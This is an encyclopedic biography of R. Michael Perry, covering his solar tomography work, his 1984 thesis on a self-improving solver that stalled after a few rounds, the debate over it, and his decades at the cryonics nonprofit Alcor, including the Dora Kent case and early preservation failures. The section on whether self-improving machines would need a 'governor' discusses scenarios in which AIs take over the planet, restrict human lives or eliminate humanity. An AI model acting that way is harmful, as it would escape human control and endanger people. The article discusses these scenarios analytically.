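# R. Michael Perry: computer scientist, Alcor staff member and immortalist writer

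## Who was R. Michael Perry, and how did he come to cryonics?

R. Michael Perry (1947–2026) was a computer scientist who spent nearly four decades at the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, a nonprofit in Scottsdale, Arizona. Alcor stores people at very low temperatures after legal death, in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Before that, Perry wrote a doctoral thesis on a computer program that tried to make itself a better problem-solver, an early experiment with self-improving artificial intelligence (AI). At Alcor he looked after the stored patients and wrote a column on the history of the field. In his book *Forever for All* (2000), he argued that science could eventually bring back everyone who has ever died.

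Perry's work matters partly because he tried out an idea about machine intelligence that others had mostly speculated about, and published a frank account of how little came of it. Much of what cryonicists know of their own past also comes from him. The obituary in the Cryonics Society's *FutureNews* calls him the movement's unofficial chronicler, and his column ran from November 1990 until his death. He wrote as an insider who belonged to Alcor and worked for it, and he is now one of its patients.

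### Cryonics, Alcor and neuropreservation

Cryonics is the practice of preserving a legally dead person at very low temperature so that some later technology might restore them to life. Once a doctor has declared death, a team cools the body and replaces the blood with a cryoprotectant, a kind of medical antifreeze, to limit damage from ice crystals. They then lower the temperature to that of liquid nitrogen, −196 °C, where chemical change all but stops. If the cryoprotectant is concentrated enough, it and the water set into a glassy solid without ice, a process called vitrification. Some researchers favor first fixing the tissue with aldehydes, which lock proteins in place by cross-linking them.

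All this assumes that memory and personality reside in the physical structure of the brain and do not depend on uninterrupted brain activity. Surgery offers some evidence that a mind can survive a pause in that activity. In deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, surgeons chill a patient and stop the circulation until the brain shows no electrical activity, and patients routinely recover full neurological function after half an hour in that state. But those patients stay well above freezing and their brains are not filled with antifreeze, so their recovery does not show that a mind could survive cryonic preservation.

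Historians usually trace the modern cryonics movement to a book that Robert Ettinger published in 1962. The first cryonics patient, James Bedford, went into storage on January 12, 1967. Several hundred people have followed him worldwide, and thousands more have signed up. Nobody has revived any of them. Many scientists are skeptical of the practice, and some critics call it quackery.

Fred and Linda Chamberlain founded Alcor in California in 1972. Perry later wrote *An Institutional History of Alcor* for its fiftieth anniversary on February 23, 2022. Alcor preserved its first person, Fred Chamberlain's father, in 1976, and moved its patients to Arizona in 1994. "Patient" is Alcor's own word for someone it has preserved, and implies that the person may still be recoverable. Most members pay for the procedure with life insurance that names Alcor as the beneficiary. Alcor was tiny when Perry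 joined, with about 50 members in 1985. By October 2023 it had 1,927 members, 222 of whom were already patients.

More than half of those patients, 116, had chosen neuropreservation, in which Alcor preserves only the head or brain. The argument for it follows from the assumption about memory. If the brain holds everything that makes a person who they are, a technology that could repair a preserved brain could presumably also supply a new body. Storing a brain is also faster and cheaper than storing a whole person. Perry chose neuropreservation for himself.

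Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026), in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, polled 334 US physicians. They asked each one to imagine a patient preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, whose brain scans and biopsies showed intact structure down to the synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. The physicians then estimated the probability that a significant amount of the information behind long-term memory and personality remained, so that revival might be possible even in the distant future. The median answer was 25.5%. This estimate assumes near-perfect preservation, so it does not describe an ordinary patient's chances. When asked more loosely whether preservation could allow some form of revival, 47.0% of the physicians found the idea implausible and 27.9% plausible. Kendziorra also heads a cryonics company, Tomorrow.Bio.

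In the second publication, *Ultrastructural and Histological Cryopreservation of Mammalian Brains by Vitrification* (2026), the cryobiologist Greg Fahy and his colleagues at 21st Century Medicine report that they vitrified whole rabbit brains with M22, the cryoprotectant that Alcor uses, and found no visible ice damage on rewarming. The brains had shrunk badly because M22 draws water out of the tissue, but they re-expanded when the team washed out some of the M22. The human samples all came from L. Stephen Coles, a researcher on aging who died in 2014. Fahy discussed Coles's part in the work on The Alcor Podcast. Biopsies from Coles's brain formed no ice, and under the electron microscope the cells and synapses looked dehydrated but mostly intact. As one reader observed in *Honey I shrunk the brain*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, the team examined the rehydrated human tissue only with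 a light microscope, which cannot show whether the connections between neurons are still traceable. Most researchers think a preserved memory would depend on those connections.

### Mathematics, programming and the solar corona

According to Alcor's staff biography, Perry earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics from the University of Chicago in 1969. He worked as a computer programmer from 1968 to 1987, including throughout his graduate study. The biography also lists several papers and technical reports he wrote on computerized tomography, for uses "ranging from medicine to solar physics."

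Tomography is the reconstruction of an object's interior from measurements that pass through it in many directions. The hospital CT scanner is the familiar example. Perry's best-documented work applied the method to the corona, the thin outer atmosphere of the Sun. An instrument called a K-coronameter records the faint sunlight that free electrons in the corona scatter toward the Earth, and what astronomers want from it is the density of those electrons at every point in space. The trouble is that each reading lumps together all the electrons along one line of sight. In symbols, a reading *B* is a weighted sum along the line,

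*B* = ∫ *w*(*s*) *n*(*s*) d*s*,

where *n*(*s*) is the unknown electron density at the point *s* and *w*(*s*) is a known factor for how strongly an electron at that point scatters light toward the instrument. A single reading cannot settle *n*. A small dense cloud and a long thin one seen end-on may look equally bright.

Many readings can determine it approximately if their lines cross the same region at different angles. A CT scanner gets these angles by circling the patient, but an astronomer on Earth has to wait about four weeks for the Sun to turn and assume that the corona doesn't change much in that time.

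Perry was in his mid-twenties when Altschuler and Perry (1972), *On determining the electron density distribution of the solar corona*, addressed this problem in *Solar Physics*. Perry and Altschuler's *Improved Three-dimensional Mapping of the Electron Density Distribution of the Solar Corona* followed the same year. The improved maps showed how the pattern of densities changed with height above the Sun. Perry and Altschuler could use them to distinguish a coronal condensation, a compact dense patch, from a streamer, a long ray reaching outward. They could also follow a streamer upward and measure how far it leaned from the vertical. They had the computer draw the corona as seen from above the Sun's north or south pole, a view that no telescope on Earth can get.

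Nearly ten years later, when Perry was a doctoral student, the pair wrote another technical report, *Search for Optimal Three-dimensional Mapping of the Solar Corona From K-coronameter Data* (1981). A biography of Perry from the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, lists two more titles, "Computerized Multi-Angular Tomography" and "Software Aid for Optimizing 0–1 Matrices." By then Perry was evidently in the habit of searching for the best answer among many candidates, and this kind of search became the framework of his thesis.

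### From computing to cryonics

Perry's thesis grew out of an idea he had in about 1965, while in high school. He imagined a computer that worked on improving its own intelligence. Each improvement would make it a little better at finding the next, so the gains would compound. He told this story in "In Search of the Spike," a 1999 column in Alcor's magazine *Cryonics*. The Spike, which he also called the Singularity, is a hypothetical period of extremely fast change that would begin when machine intelligence passes human intelligence.

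Perry had already chosen his dissertation subject when he enrolled in the computer science department at the University of Colorado in 1976. He received a master's degree in 1979 and a doctorate in 1984. Each degree required a dissertation, but he regarded the two as a single project. He had the doctoral thesis, *Toward Self-Optimization of Machine Intelligence*, privately published, and he estimated that it sold perhaps ten copies. General Motors bought one, but Perry never heard whether the company found a use for it.

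He wanted to continue his research but found little demand for it in the job market, so, he wrote, he turned to "another long-standing interest, cryonics, for a livelihood." He was still working as a programmer until 1987, three years after his doctorate, so he could find work in computing, though not in the one line of research he cared about. He then gave up programming for a much less secure living. During his first period at Alcor he was a volunteer, living on about $400 a month from a benefactor.

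A promotional profile from 24-7 Press Release traces Perry's interest in cryonics to the plot of a science fiction series. According to the profile, he had "never liked the idea of death" even as a child, and had considered cryonics a serious possibility since his undergraduate years. That would put the start of his interest in the late 1960s, around the time of Bedford's preservation. The profile is flattering and appeared long after the events, but better evidence also suggests a long-standing interest. The person who introduced Perry's talk *Christian Atheist Universal Immortalism* said he had had cryonics arrangements since the 1970s. Alcor's biography dates his membership there to 1984.

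These two dates are compatible. Alcor was not the only cryonics organization in the 1970s, so Perry could have made his first arrangements with another one and moved to Alcor later, though this is a guess because none of these accounts names the earlier provider. He had planned for his own preservation before he finished his doctorate, perhaps before he started it, and he joined Alcor in the year he received the degree. His interest in cryonics therefore came before his career in AI research stalled. He kept the same beliefs when he failed to find research work and earned his living another way.

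Sources differ slightly on when Perry began his career at Alcor. The Cryonics Society's obituary gives 1987 as the year he joined as care services manager. Alcor says it hired him in 1989, after he had volunteered for two years. Perry's own account supports the later date for paid work, since he described himself as a volunteer during a legal crisis that began in December 1987.

Perry saw his move from AI to cryonics as a move between related subjects. He argued in the 1999 column that a superhuman machine intelligence could work out the medicine and molecular-scale tools needed to revive cryonics patients. But people also had to avoid death to benefit from AI. "With death, not even smart AI would help you much, I figured," he wrote of his early days at Alcor. He admitted that the job was very different from what he had spent years preparing for, but with death still so prevalent, it did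 not seem inappropriate to him.

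## What did his experiment with self-improving AI find?

Perry's program improved its own problem-solving, but the gains stopped after two or three rounds. He had hoped they would keep building on each other, as he had imagined in high school. His 1984 thesis implemented that idea as a computer program. In 1999 he retold the project for ordinary readers in *Cryonics*, comparing himself to a man chasing the horizon.

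### How the solver worked

Perry first had to decide what would make a problem-solver "smarter". A program can do badly because it never reaches an acceptable answer or because it takes far too long. Perry chose a class of problems for which a solver would eventually reach an acceptable answer, so that only speed mattered.

A program that prints random strings of text and checks whether each one is a valid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem will eventually print a proof, because one exists. The same method works for any other provable theorem, but it would take longer than anyone could wait. Perry likened it to monkeys at typewriters, watched by someone who can recognize great literature.

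Another drawback of theorem-proving as a model was that a proof is either right or wrong, so a program that fails to find one may produce nothing useful. Perry also wanted to build a better solver, not prove a statement about one. He therefore treated every problem as a search for the best object of some kind, and he did not require the search to end. He called this limiting optimization. The solver produces a series of improving candidates, an "optimizing sequence," much as car makers have improved their models for a century without reaching a final one.

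A problem in Perry's format had four parts:

- The *seed* was the object from which the search started.
- The *productions program* generated new objects, beginning with the seed.
- The *termination program* put an object into finished form as a candidate solution.
- The *evaluator* gave each candidate a numerical rating, normally between 0 and 1.

In symbols, let *T*(*x*) be the finished form of an object *x* and let *E* be the evaluator. The solver looks for objects *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on such that

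*E*(*T*(*x*₁)) < *E*(*T*(*x*₂)) < *E*(*T*(*x*₃)) < …,

with the ratings climbing toward the best attainable one.

The productions program left some steps open, offering menus of alternatives, and the solver used its intelligence to choose among them. Perry pictured the candidates as points in a hilly landscape, where a point's altitude is its rating. A smarter solver makes better choices and so reaches high ground sooner.

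One of his examples was the Traveling Salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour of all the cities in a region. Here an object is a list of cities in the order visited. The seed could be any such list, and the productions program could offer ways to rearrange it. The evaluator rates shorter tours higher. If the solver has to stop early, it still has a usable tour. Perry thought theorem-proving could have the same advantage if the evaluator gave partial credit for a growing body of mathematical results.

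### Setting the solver to work on itself

A computer program is also a string of text, so one program can work on another or alter a copy of itself. Perry often used Lisp, a language well suited to writing programs that write programs. The solver could then work on what he called "the Big problem," the search for the best problem-solver.

The evaluator for this search was an "IQ test." The computer generated a set of test problems and scored each candidate from 0 to 1 by its average performance on them. A longer test gave a more reliable score but took more time, so the test came in different versions. Perry showed that, with unlimited time for testing, the sequence of solvers would approach an optimal intelligence. But the random-text program will also find its proof given unlimited time, so only a run on a real machine could show whether self-improvement was fast.

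Perry used the solver itself as the seed and let it search for an upgrade. The main run took about 90 minutes on a VAX-11/780, a computer of the late 1970s. The solver produced a version of itself that had a different mix of heuristics, or problem-solving tricks, and scored higher on the IQ test. Perry then gave the new version the same task, with itself as the seed. After two or three rounds, the solver could find no further improvement in the time he allowed. He wrote that it was "still very far from spectacular," and he was sure it had no practical value for AI.

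A rising IQ score could mean only that the solver had adapted to its own test. Perry also tried the original and an improved solver on a Traveling Salesman problem that he had kept out of the test. Given the same number of steps, the improved solver usually found a shorter tour, which is fair evidence that it had learned something of wider use. But steps did not all take the same amount of machine time. When Perry compared the solvers by machine time, the improved one was clearly ahead when both began with a naive heuristic, but not when they began with more advanced ones. The improved solver chose its steps better, but choosing them apparently took more machine time.

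### Joe, Pete and the limits of a head start

Perry hoped that self-improvement would snowball, partly because of an analogy he drew in the thesis's introduction. For several hundred million years, he argued, animal evolution mostly perfected specialized tools such as teeth, claws and wings. Then, a few million years ago, the main line of development shifted to a general-purpose tool, the brain of early humans. Human technology followed the same course when the computer arrived after millennia of specialized tools. Perry expected software to do so too, once AI grew powerful enough to improve itself. These precedents suggest that a general-purpose tool can arrive late and come to dominate, but they give little indication of how fast bootstrapping would be, because the human brain did not evolve by redesigning itself.

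He also had a more direct argument, which he later explained with two imaginary solvers. If Joe is smarter than Pete, Joe should be better than Pete at improving Joe. Joe's successor should be better still, and so on. When Perry wrote the thesis, he took it for granted that this would make bootstrapping a quick route to high intelligence.

Years later he noticed a weakness: a solver can use bootstrapping while working on a problem. Suppose 24 hours of bootstrapping, starting from a solver called Pete, produce another called Joe, and both then face a problem that will take a month. Pete can spend the first day bootstrapping, then proceed as Joe would. It finishes only a day after Joe, so Joe hasn't outclassed it.

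The size of the effect is easy to work out. Let *b* be the time needed to turn Pete into Joe, and let *t* be the time Joe needs for the problem. Pete needs at most *b* + *t*, so the ratio of its time to Joe's is at most

(*b* + *t*)/*t* = 1 + *b*/*t*.

Joe's head start matters less the longer the problem takes. If Pete spends a day bootstrapping and the problem takes Joe 30 days, Pete takes about 3% longer than Joe. If Joe needs only an hour, Pete could take 25 times as long by the same formula.

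Perry concluded that bootstrapping was not "the Big Fix," though he thought it could be useful and deserved more serious attention. He went further in a footnote, suggesting that the argument put a built-in limit on any spiral of self-improvement. That doesn't follow, because the argument limits only Joe's lead over Pete, not how far either of them can improve.

Suppose, for illustration, that bootstrapping doubled a solver's ability every day. Pete would always be one day behind Joe, as Perry said. Ten days of bootstrapping would make each solver about a thousand times as capable as when it began. But Joe would always be twice as capable as Pete, and the absolute difference between them would keep growing. That one-day lead could decide a contest with only one winner. Perry's argument also works only if Pete can bootstrap as well as Joe did and can determine when bootstrapping is worth the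 time.

### Why did the improvement stop?

In September 1999, Perry's column prompted Hal Finney, a programmer who later received the first Bitcoin transaction, to start a discussion on the Extropians mailing list. The list was an email forum for people who hoped to use technology to overcome human limits. *Mike Perry's work on self-improving AI* (Finney, 1999) describes the program as a solver that altered a copy of itself, tested the copy, and was eventually replaced by the improved version. Finney did not think the program's failure ruled out self-improving AI in general, because the program had few techniques and Perry had deliberately given it a simple starting point. But he saw two ways in which more ambitious programs might also fail.

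One possibility was that the solver had reached a local optimum. In Perry's landscape, this is the top of a small hill, where every nearby step leads down. A climber that only goes up will stay there even if there is a mountain across the valley. People can see when a simple program has missed better strategies, but Finney doubted that they could tell when a mind at least as intelligent as their own was stuck in the same way.

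His other explanation was that the solver became harder to improve as it became smarter. Finney borrowed the idea of gain from physics, where it measures how strongly a system amplifies a signal, and defined

intelligence gain = (percentage increase in intelligence) / (percentage increase in complexity).

If a program has to become 20% more complicated to become 10% smarter, its gain is 0.5. The difficulty of improving it grows faster than its ability, so progress slows. If it can become 50% smarter while growing only 25% more complicated, its gain is 2, and each improvement allows a larger one. Finney added that the gain could change, so a program might improve rapidly for a while before its gain fell well below 1.

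Finney's formula is a helpful way to think about the problem, but he had no measurements to put into it. The dividing line at 1 also depends on how one measures intelligence and complexity, and there is no agreed scale for either. Perry's Traveling Salesman test gives slight indirect support, since the improved solver's better choices seem to have taken more machine time. But running time is different from the difficulty of improving the program, which was Finney's concern.

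Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, thought Finney was reading too much into a simple program. He replied that the solver's limited set of heuristics applied to a limited set of problems and could achieve only a limited set of improvements (Yudkowsky, 1999). After making those, it might work faster but could not do anything fundamentally new. He compared it with EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program that modified its own heuristics and also ran out of improvements. Yudkowsky judged Perry's program the less sophisticated of the two, but he was relying on Finney's short description of it.

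Yudkowsky thought that if a more advanced program could not recognize that it was stuck at a local optimum and think its way out, it probably could not understand its own design at all. It would therefore fail as a "seed AI," his term for a system able to start improving itself. Matt Gingell, another member of the list, doubted that there was any general escape. Gingell (1999) pointed out that any hill-climbing method can get stuck, depending on the shape of the landscape, and that a program trying to learn better ways of searching has to search for those too.

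Yudkowsky's own proposal was for a complex mind to improve itself one part at a time. He wrote that general heuristics in EURISKO could work on specialized ones, and he credited this arrangement with keeping the program improving for longer than any other. It eventually stalled because the two kinds of heuristic were too similar. In a message dated September 8, 1999, which the list's archive preserves without a sender's name, the writer questioned whether working in parts would be enough. The writer argued that a person with an IQ of 50 could make no progress on their own program, and that a person of normal intelligence might not either. Even an AI twice as intelligent as a human might not see how to build one three times as intelligent. The writer called the idea of a self-made super-AI "an article of faith unsupported by facts."

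Perry's column also leaves open the simpler possibility that the program ran out of time. He wrote that the last solver could not improve itself "in the allotted time." It may have been at the top of a hill, or it may have needed longer than Perry gave it. A much faster computer could have helped to settle the question, and by 1999 he had one on his desk. He cited a chart that rated the VAX at about 1,000 calculations per second and a 1998 Pentium II at 100 million. He called this a 10,000-fold increase, although those figures give 100,000-fold.

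Perry said he intended to find out what the faster machine could do. Finney wondered whether a million times more computing power might be all the program needed. Yudkowsky replied that more speed would only produce the same results sooner. Perry did not mention any rerun when he reviewed a history of AI for Alcor's magazine ten years later.

Other researchers had similar disappointments. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, described a belief among AI researchers that unlimited self-improvement was a "bootstrap fallacy," because one learning program after another had stopped improving at a low level. One explanation was that fast learning requires strong built-in assumptions, which narrow what a program can learn and make it more likely to get stuck. Hall did not accept that this had to be true of every system. The scientific community keeps finding new ideas and building on them, even though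 no individual scientist can learn without limit. Hall suspected that a mind above some threshold of ability could go on improving itself, and that the failed programs had all been below it. Perry's solver was so far below any such threshold that its failure cannot show whether one exists.

### Would the machines need a governor?

Perry discovered during his doctoral research that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, had described the same spiral of self-improvement in 1968. Minsky warned that once the spiral began, it might be "hard to perfect a reliable 'governor' to restrain it." A governor is a device that keeps an engine from running too fast. Perry wrote in *Cryonics* that the warning had not worried him much in the 1980s and still did not.

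He gave two reasons. The first was the argument about Joe and Pete, which he thought supplied a natural governor. But that argument compares two programs that can both bootstrap. A person cannot spend a day rewriting their own brain, so someone facing a self-improving machine is not in Pete's position. The argument also deals only with how quickly a solver reaches its goals, not with whether people would like those goals or could change them.

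Perry's second reason was that he expected AIs to help people increase their own mental powers, or to serve as extensions of their minds. Humans, "or the more-than-humans we shall become," would then keep up with the machines and stay in charge. This is possible, but only if the machines are willing to help and people improve fast enough to keep pace. Perry did not explain why either should be true, which someone who shared Minsky's concern would want to know. His own program was harmless because it was weak, so it offers no reassurance on this point.

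His later writing was still hopeful but took the danger more seriously. In a review of Daniel Crevier's history of AI in *Cryonics Magazine 2009-1*, Perry (2009) wrote that the technology could become "history's greatest innovation" and lead to a Singularity that freed people from disease, aging and drudgery. He also described Crevier's darker scenarios. In one, AIs take over the planet and either keep humans as dependents or eliminate them. In another, they destroy privacy and restrict how people live. Perry did not say how likely he thought the bad outcomes were, though he observed that Crevier leaned toward optimism.

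Ten years later, in an article on *Frankenstein* for *Cryonics* (2019), Perry wrote that people should not dismiss the fear that advanced AIs might do away with the human species. He suggested that such machines might see humans much as many humans see cockroaches. He remained confident that technology, "properly developed and applied," could bring something like heaven. He also argued that humans might be destined to become programs themselves, running in something more durable than a biological body. People who made that change could perhaps improve themselves as an AI could, which would put them in Pete's position. The article does not explain how people would stay safe until then.

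### Self-improving AI in 2025 and 2026

Self-improvement has since gone well beyond two or three rounds. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI coding system that rewrites its own code, improved over 80 generations from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a common programming test, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another called Polyglot, according to Fortune (2025). The best hand-written system for Polyglot scored 16%. The gains held when researchers changed the underlying AI model or the programming language, a broader check than Perry's single Traveling Salesman problem. But in a 2026 abstract that the user pegasus posted on the forum Hacker News, researchers point out that rewriting one's own code is itself a coding task, so a system that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself. They argue that this does not generally hold for other skills. Perry saw a similar limit in his own approach in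 1999, when he wrote that a self-contained program like his would need a good deal of "coaching from the outside" before it could address real-world problems.

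## What did he do at Alcor and in the immortalist societies?

At Alcor, Perry watched over the patients, programmed some of the tools used to preserve them, and wrote the history of cryonics. He went from volunteer to paid employee in 1989. The Lifeboat Foundation biography lists his job as Patient Caretaker, and a later one, The Org's *R. Michael Perry*, lists it as Care Services Manager, but both describe the same duties.

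### Looking after the patients

Perry monitored Alcor's dewars, the large vacuum-insulated flasks of liquid nitrogen that hold its patients. The nitrogen slowly boils away, so someone has to keep checking the level and topping it up. He also kept the patient log books for many years and guarded the building outside working hours. Alcor had six patients and two full-time staff when it moved to Riverside, California, in 1987, and 27 patients and a staff of seven by early 1993.

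Perry also wrote or helped write programs to automate the cooldown and model perfusion, the stage in which a team pumps cryoprotectant through the blood vessels. His diary for December 1987 shows why the cooldown was worth automating. He spent a whole day writing down one patient's temperature every 15 minutes, with occasional relief from colleagues. The next night he slept through two alarms, and nobody recorded the last two degrees of that stage of cooling. He called it "a potentially stupid mistake," though it did no harm.

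He also worked on Alcor's magazine, whose editor thanked him in September 1992 as a columnist, proofreader and "general recipient of thankless tasks." The following month, a reader complained that nobody at Alcor, including Perry, "who is a computer scientist," really understood its computer network. According to *Mike Perry*, a posthumous tribute from the Mormon Transhumanist Association, he often stayed at the facility for days at a time.

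### The Dora Kent case

Perry was still a volunteer, living on his $400 a month, when Alcor nearly lost its patients to the county coroner. Dora Kent was an 83-year-old retired dressmaker and the mother of Saul Kent, a longtime cryonics activist. She had pneumonia and seemed close to death. On December 9, 1987, Alcor moved her from a nursing home to its own building so the team could begin work as soon as she died.

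Perry kept a diary of what followed, which *Cryonics* (1992) began printing five years later. On the night of December 10 the team took Kent off oxygen. She stopped breathing at about 11:30, and Mike Darwin, then Alcor's president, revived her with mouth-to-mouth resuscitation. Her heart stopped at about 12:25 a.m. Darwin and his colleague Jerry Leaf each confirmed this with a stethoscope before the team started the procedure, a neuropreservation. But no physician was there to pronounce her dead, so her death became a matter for the coroner.

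The Riverside County coroner first concluded that Kent had died naturally, of pneumonia, but changed the finding to homicide in January 1988. According to Alcor's *Dora Kent* (1988), he did so because her body had distributed and metabolized barbiturates, which he took to mean that she was alive when she received them. Alcor replied that the team gave her the drugs after legal death, to reduce her brain's need for oxygen, and that chest compressions and a heart-lung machine then carried them around her body. Artificial circulation could explain the finding, so the drugs alone did not show which side was right. Perry was a member of the team, and his entries for that night support Alcor's account that it was trying to keep Kent alive until it was ready, but they do not mention barbiturates.

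Curt Hinman, a deputy district attorney, questioned whether Kent was really dead if the drugs were there to stop her from reviving. "If they keep her from waking up, that's murder," he told a local newspaper. Alcor answered that Kent was not to be resuscitated, and that she would not have started breathing again unless someone had restarted her circulation. The same question applies to other cryonics patients, because cryonics teams routinely restore a patient's circulation just after a doctor declares death.

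The coroner, Raymond Carrillo, wanted to examine Kent's head. In a newspaper report that *Cryonics* (1992) reprinted, he said she might have died of natural causes but he couldn't confirm this without the head. He might drop the case if an autopsy ruled out obvious causes such as bullet holes. His request was ordinary for a possible homicide investigation, but to Alcor it meant destroying the patient. By New Year's Eve the head was no longer in the building.

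Perry spent nights alone at the facility over Christmas, taking calls from reporters. He told one radio station that Alcor charged $100,000 for a whole body and $35,000 for a head, and declined to discuss Kent. On January 7, 1988, deputies arrived with a search warrant. When they failed to find the head, they handcuffed Perry and three others, and the police held six people for several hours. Two deputies questioned Perry about the head and a missing videotape. He wrote that he did not know where they were, and he refused to comment without a lawyer. The deputies also seized his diary. At the station, an employee asked whether people who came back with new bodies would have the same fingerprints, and Perry said he thought they would.

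Alcor obtained a court order that protected Kent and the other patients from destruction. According to *Cryonics* (1989), Alcor heard in September 1989 that the district attorney was preparing 19 felony counts of practicing medicine without a license. It sued to prevent them, and prosecutors never filed charges. In 1991 the six people the police had held won a settlement of about $90,000, which they shared with their lawyers. Perry called the outcome a tacit admission of wrongdoing by the coroner's office, but the settlement was for false arrest and did not establish how Kent had died.

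Looking back in 1992, Perry thought Alcor had made a mistake by bringing a living patient into its building with "a hostile bureaucracy lurking nearby." He also believed that Alcor's defiance had saved Kent and seven other patients, all of whom he thought the coroner might otherwise have autopsied. He nearly missed most of this. When Kent arrived, he had a tentative offer of a programming job in England, and he told Darwin "I'll miss this place too" on the day she died.

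### Recording the movement's history

Before Perry had a column in Alcor's magazine, he and Max O'Connor wrote its commentary on a survey of Alcor's members and other readers in 1988–89. O'Connor, who later took the name Max More, ran Alcor from 2011 to 2020. The survey covered topics from vitamins to seatbelts. When signed-up members named the most important books in their lives, Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* tied for first place with *Engines of Creation*, K. Eric Drexler's book on molecular machines. Of the 69 members who answered the question about cardiopulmonary resuscitation, 44 knew how to do it. Alcor had only 136 members in October 1989, so the survey reached a large share of them.

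He called his long-running column "For the Record." He also edited an emailed bulletin, *Alcor News*, whose May 2004 issue included items by Chapman, Jones and colleagues (2004). In his regular feature "Revival Update," he reported research that might bring patients' revival closer. By 2024 he was writing much of the magazine, and *Cryonics* (2024) credited him with all its unattributed articles. According to the Cryonics Society, he also proposed Bedford Day, which cryonicists observe every January 12, the anniversary of James Bedford's preservation.

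Perry's 2022 history of Alcor openly described its troubles: the split after Leaf's death in 1991, the failed companies that led Alcor's founders into bankruptcy, and the six people who took charge of Alcor between 2001 and 2009. But his position as an Alcor employee and advocate made him less independent in writing about Larry Johnson, a former employee who accused Alcor in a 2009 book of mishandling the remains of the baseball player Ted Williams. Perry told that story largely by quoting Alcor's website and Johnson's later apology. Johnson withdrew the accusation in the apology, saying he was no longer certain that anyone had treated the body disrespectfully, but this does not establish what happened.

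### Why the early patients thawed

Perry's most valuable piece of history is "Suspension Failures" (Perry, 1992), a column about other organizations that reconstructs what became of the people frozen in the 1960s and 1970s. He studied records and interviewed most of those involved, including the men whom other cryonicists blamed, and he was still updating the column in 2014. He thought his dates were right to within a year or two. Of 17 documented freezings through 1973, 16 had ended in failure, and only Bedford was still frozen.

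Three organizations handled the early cases. Cryo-Care Equipment Corporation, in Phoenix, belonged to a wigmaker named Ed Hope, who gave up after about two years because he saw no profit. The Cryonics Society of New York looked after its patients reasonably well, in Perry's judgment, but relied on their families to keep paying. One family stopped after two weeks, and another patient lost his place when the son who was paying moved to Australia.

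The worst losses were at the Cryonics Society of California, under Robert Nelson. In March 1969 Nelson had one patient in a capsule and three others on dry ice at a mortuary, where the mortician no longer wanted them. Nelson and the mortician had the capsule cut open, fitted all four bodies inside, and had it welded shut again. Perry learned that some went in head first and some feet first. In May 1970 Nelson moved the capsule to an underground vault in a cemetery at Chatsworth, near Los Angeles. Relatives had stopped paying for it, but Nelson said he maintained it for another year and a half. Perry inferred from this that the four had thawed by about the end of 1971.

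A second capsule at Chatsworth, which held three people, including an eight-year-old girl, failed for a more technical reason. Such a capsule has a vacuum between its two walls, and if air leaks in, heat gets through and the nitrogen boils away faster. This one needed frequent pumping to restore the vacuum, and evidently nobody checked it often enough. Around the middle of 1974, Nelson's group found that it had been without nitrogen for "a long interval." A third capsule held two more patients, one of them a six-year-old boy, until Nelson ended their storage in 1979, bringing the losses at Chatsworth to nine.

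Relatives sued, and a court found Nelson liable for fraud. It also found that he and the mortician, Joseph Klockgether, had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. The judgment came to nearly a million dollars. Klockgether's insurer paid $400,000, but Nelson paid only about $18,000 in legal fees. "It didn't work. It failed. There was no money," Nelson had told the press. Perry reported that some cryonicists called Nelson a mass murderer and others had more sympathy for him, but Perry did not take a side.

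Perry concluded that only people who have arranged their own preservation should look after patients or pay for them. He argued that relatives who had not signed up tended to lose interest or run out of money, whereas committed cryonicists would fight for a patient they hardly knew. He cited Alcor's defense of Dora Kent as an example. He also recommended neuropreservation when money was short and pointed out that none of the failures had been a neuropreservation.

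That last fact is weaker evidence than it seems, because by Perry's account Alcor carried out the first neuropreservation in 1976, so none of the 17 early patients could have had one. His better evidence was that several later patients stayed frozen after their funding ran out because cryonicists converted them to neuropreservation. Samuel Berkowitz's family refused an offer to keep his head frozen for free and had him thawed and buried in 1983.

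His cases also show that devotion was not enough to keep a patient frozen. Nicholas DeBlasio, a policeman, tended his wife's capsule himself in a vault in New Jersey. The capsule had no gauge for the nitrogen level, and its uninsulated filling pipes let in heat and caused ice to cover the lid. In 1978 someone trying to break the ice cracked the vacuum jacket. After repairs and further failures, DeBlasio gave up in 1980, and his wife and a second patient were buried. Darwin, who helped remove the bodies, said the two were lost through "lack of sense" rather than lack of money. Bedford, however, stayed frozen because his son moved him from place to place for about two decades before Alcor took over.

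A patient who depends on one person needs that person to stay alive, solvent and competent. Alcor addressed this risk mainly by setting money aside in advance. Its patient care fund held nearly a million dollars by late 1991. In 1997 Alcor put the fund in a separate trust to protect it from lawsuits and from managers short of cash, and in 2018 it transferred more than $12 million to a new, legally separate organization. Perry described these steps in his 2022 history and linked the need for them to the early failures. They address the risk of depending on one person more directly than his rule about who should be in charge.

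His conclusions suited Alcor, which specialized in neuropreservation and employed him. But his column also contains much of the evidence someone would need to argue that cryonics organizations cannot be trusted for the long term. He included an Alcor case, in which a woman was frozen in 1990 and her will turned out to say that she did not want it. Her husband fought to keep her at Alcor, but a court ordered her burial in 1994.

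### Venturism and universal immortalism

Perry also worked for two societies that treated the defeat of death as a cause. One of them, the Society for Venturism, promoted cryonics, and the US tax authorities recognized it as a scientific and religious organization. Perry was a director and an ordained minister, and he conducted weddings and memorial services. He does not seem to have claimed to be its founder. In a 2021 article in *Cryonics* on attempts to build a community of cryonicists, he wrote that David Pizer, an Alcor member and businessman, had started the society in 1986. Perry was active in it soon afterward. He was putting together its newsletter, *Venturist Voice*, in the week before the raid on Alcor, when deputies handcuffed him, Pizer and others.

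The early disasters had worried members of the Society for Venturism, and the society's slides describe a backup plan under which it would try to rescue its preserved members if their cryonics organization failed. Coverage cost $25 a year or $1,500 for life, but the society would help only if it had enough money at the time. For another $25, a member could buy a card with instructions to the authorities not to perform an autopsy. The society also raised money for cryonicists who could not afford preservation and planned a museum of cryonics history in Mayer, Arizona.

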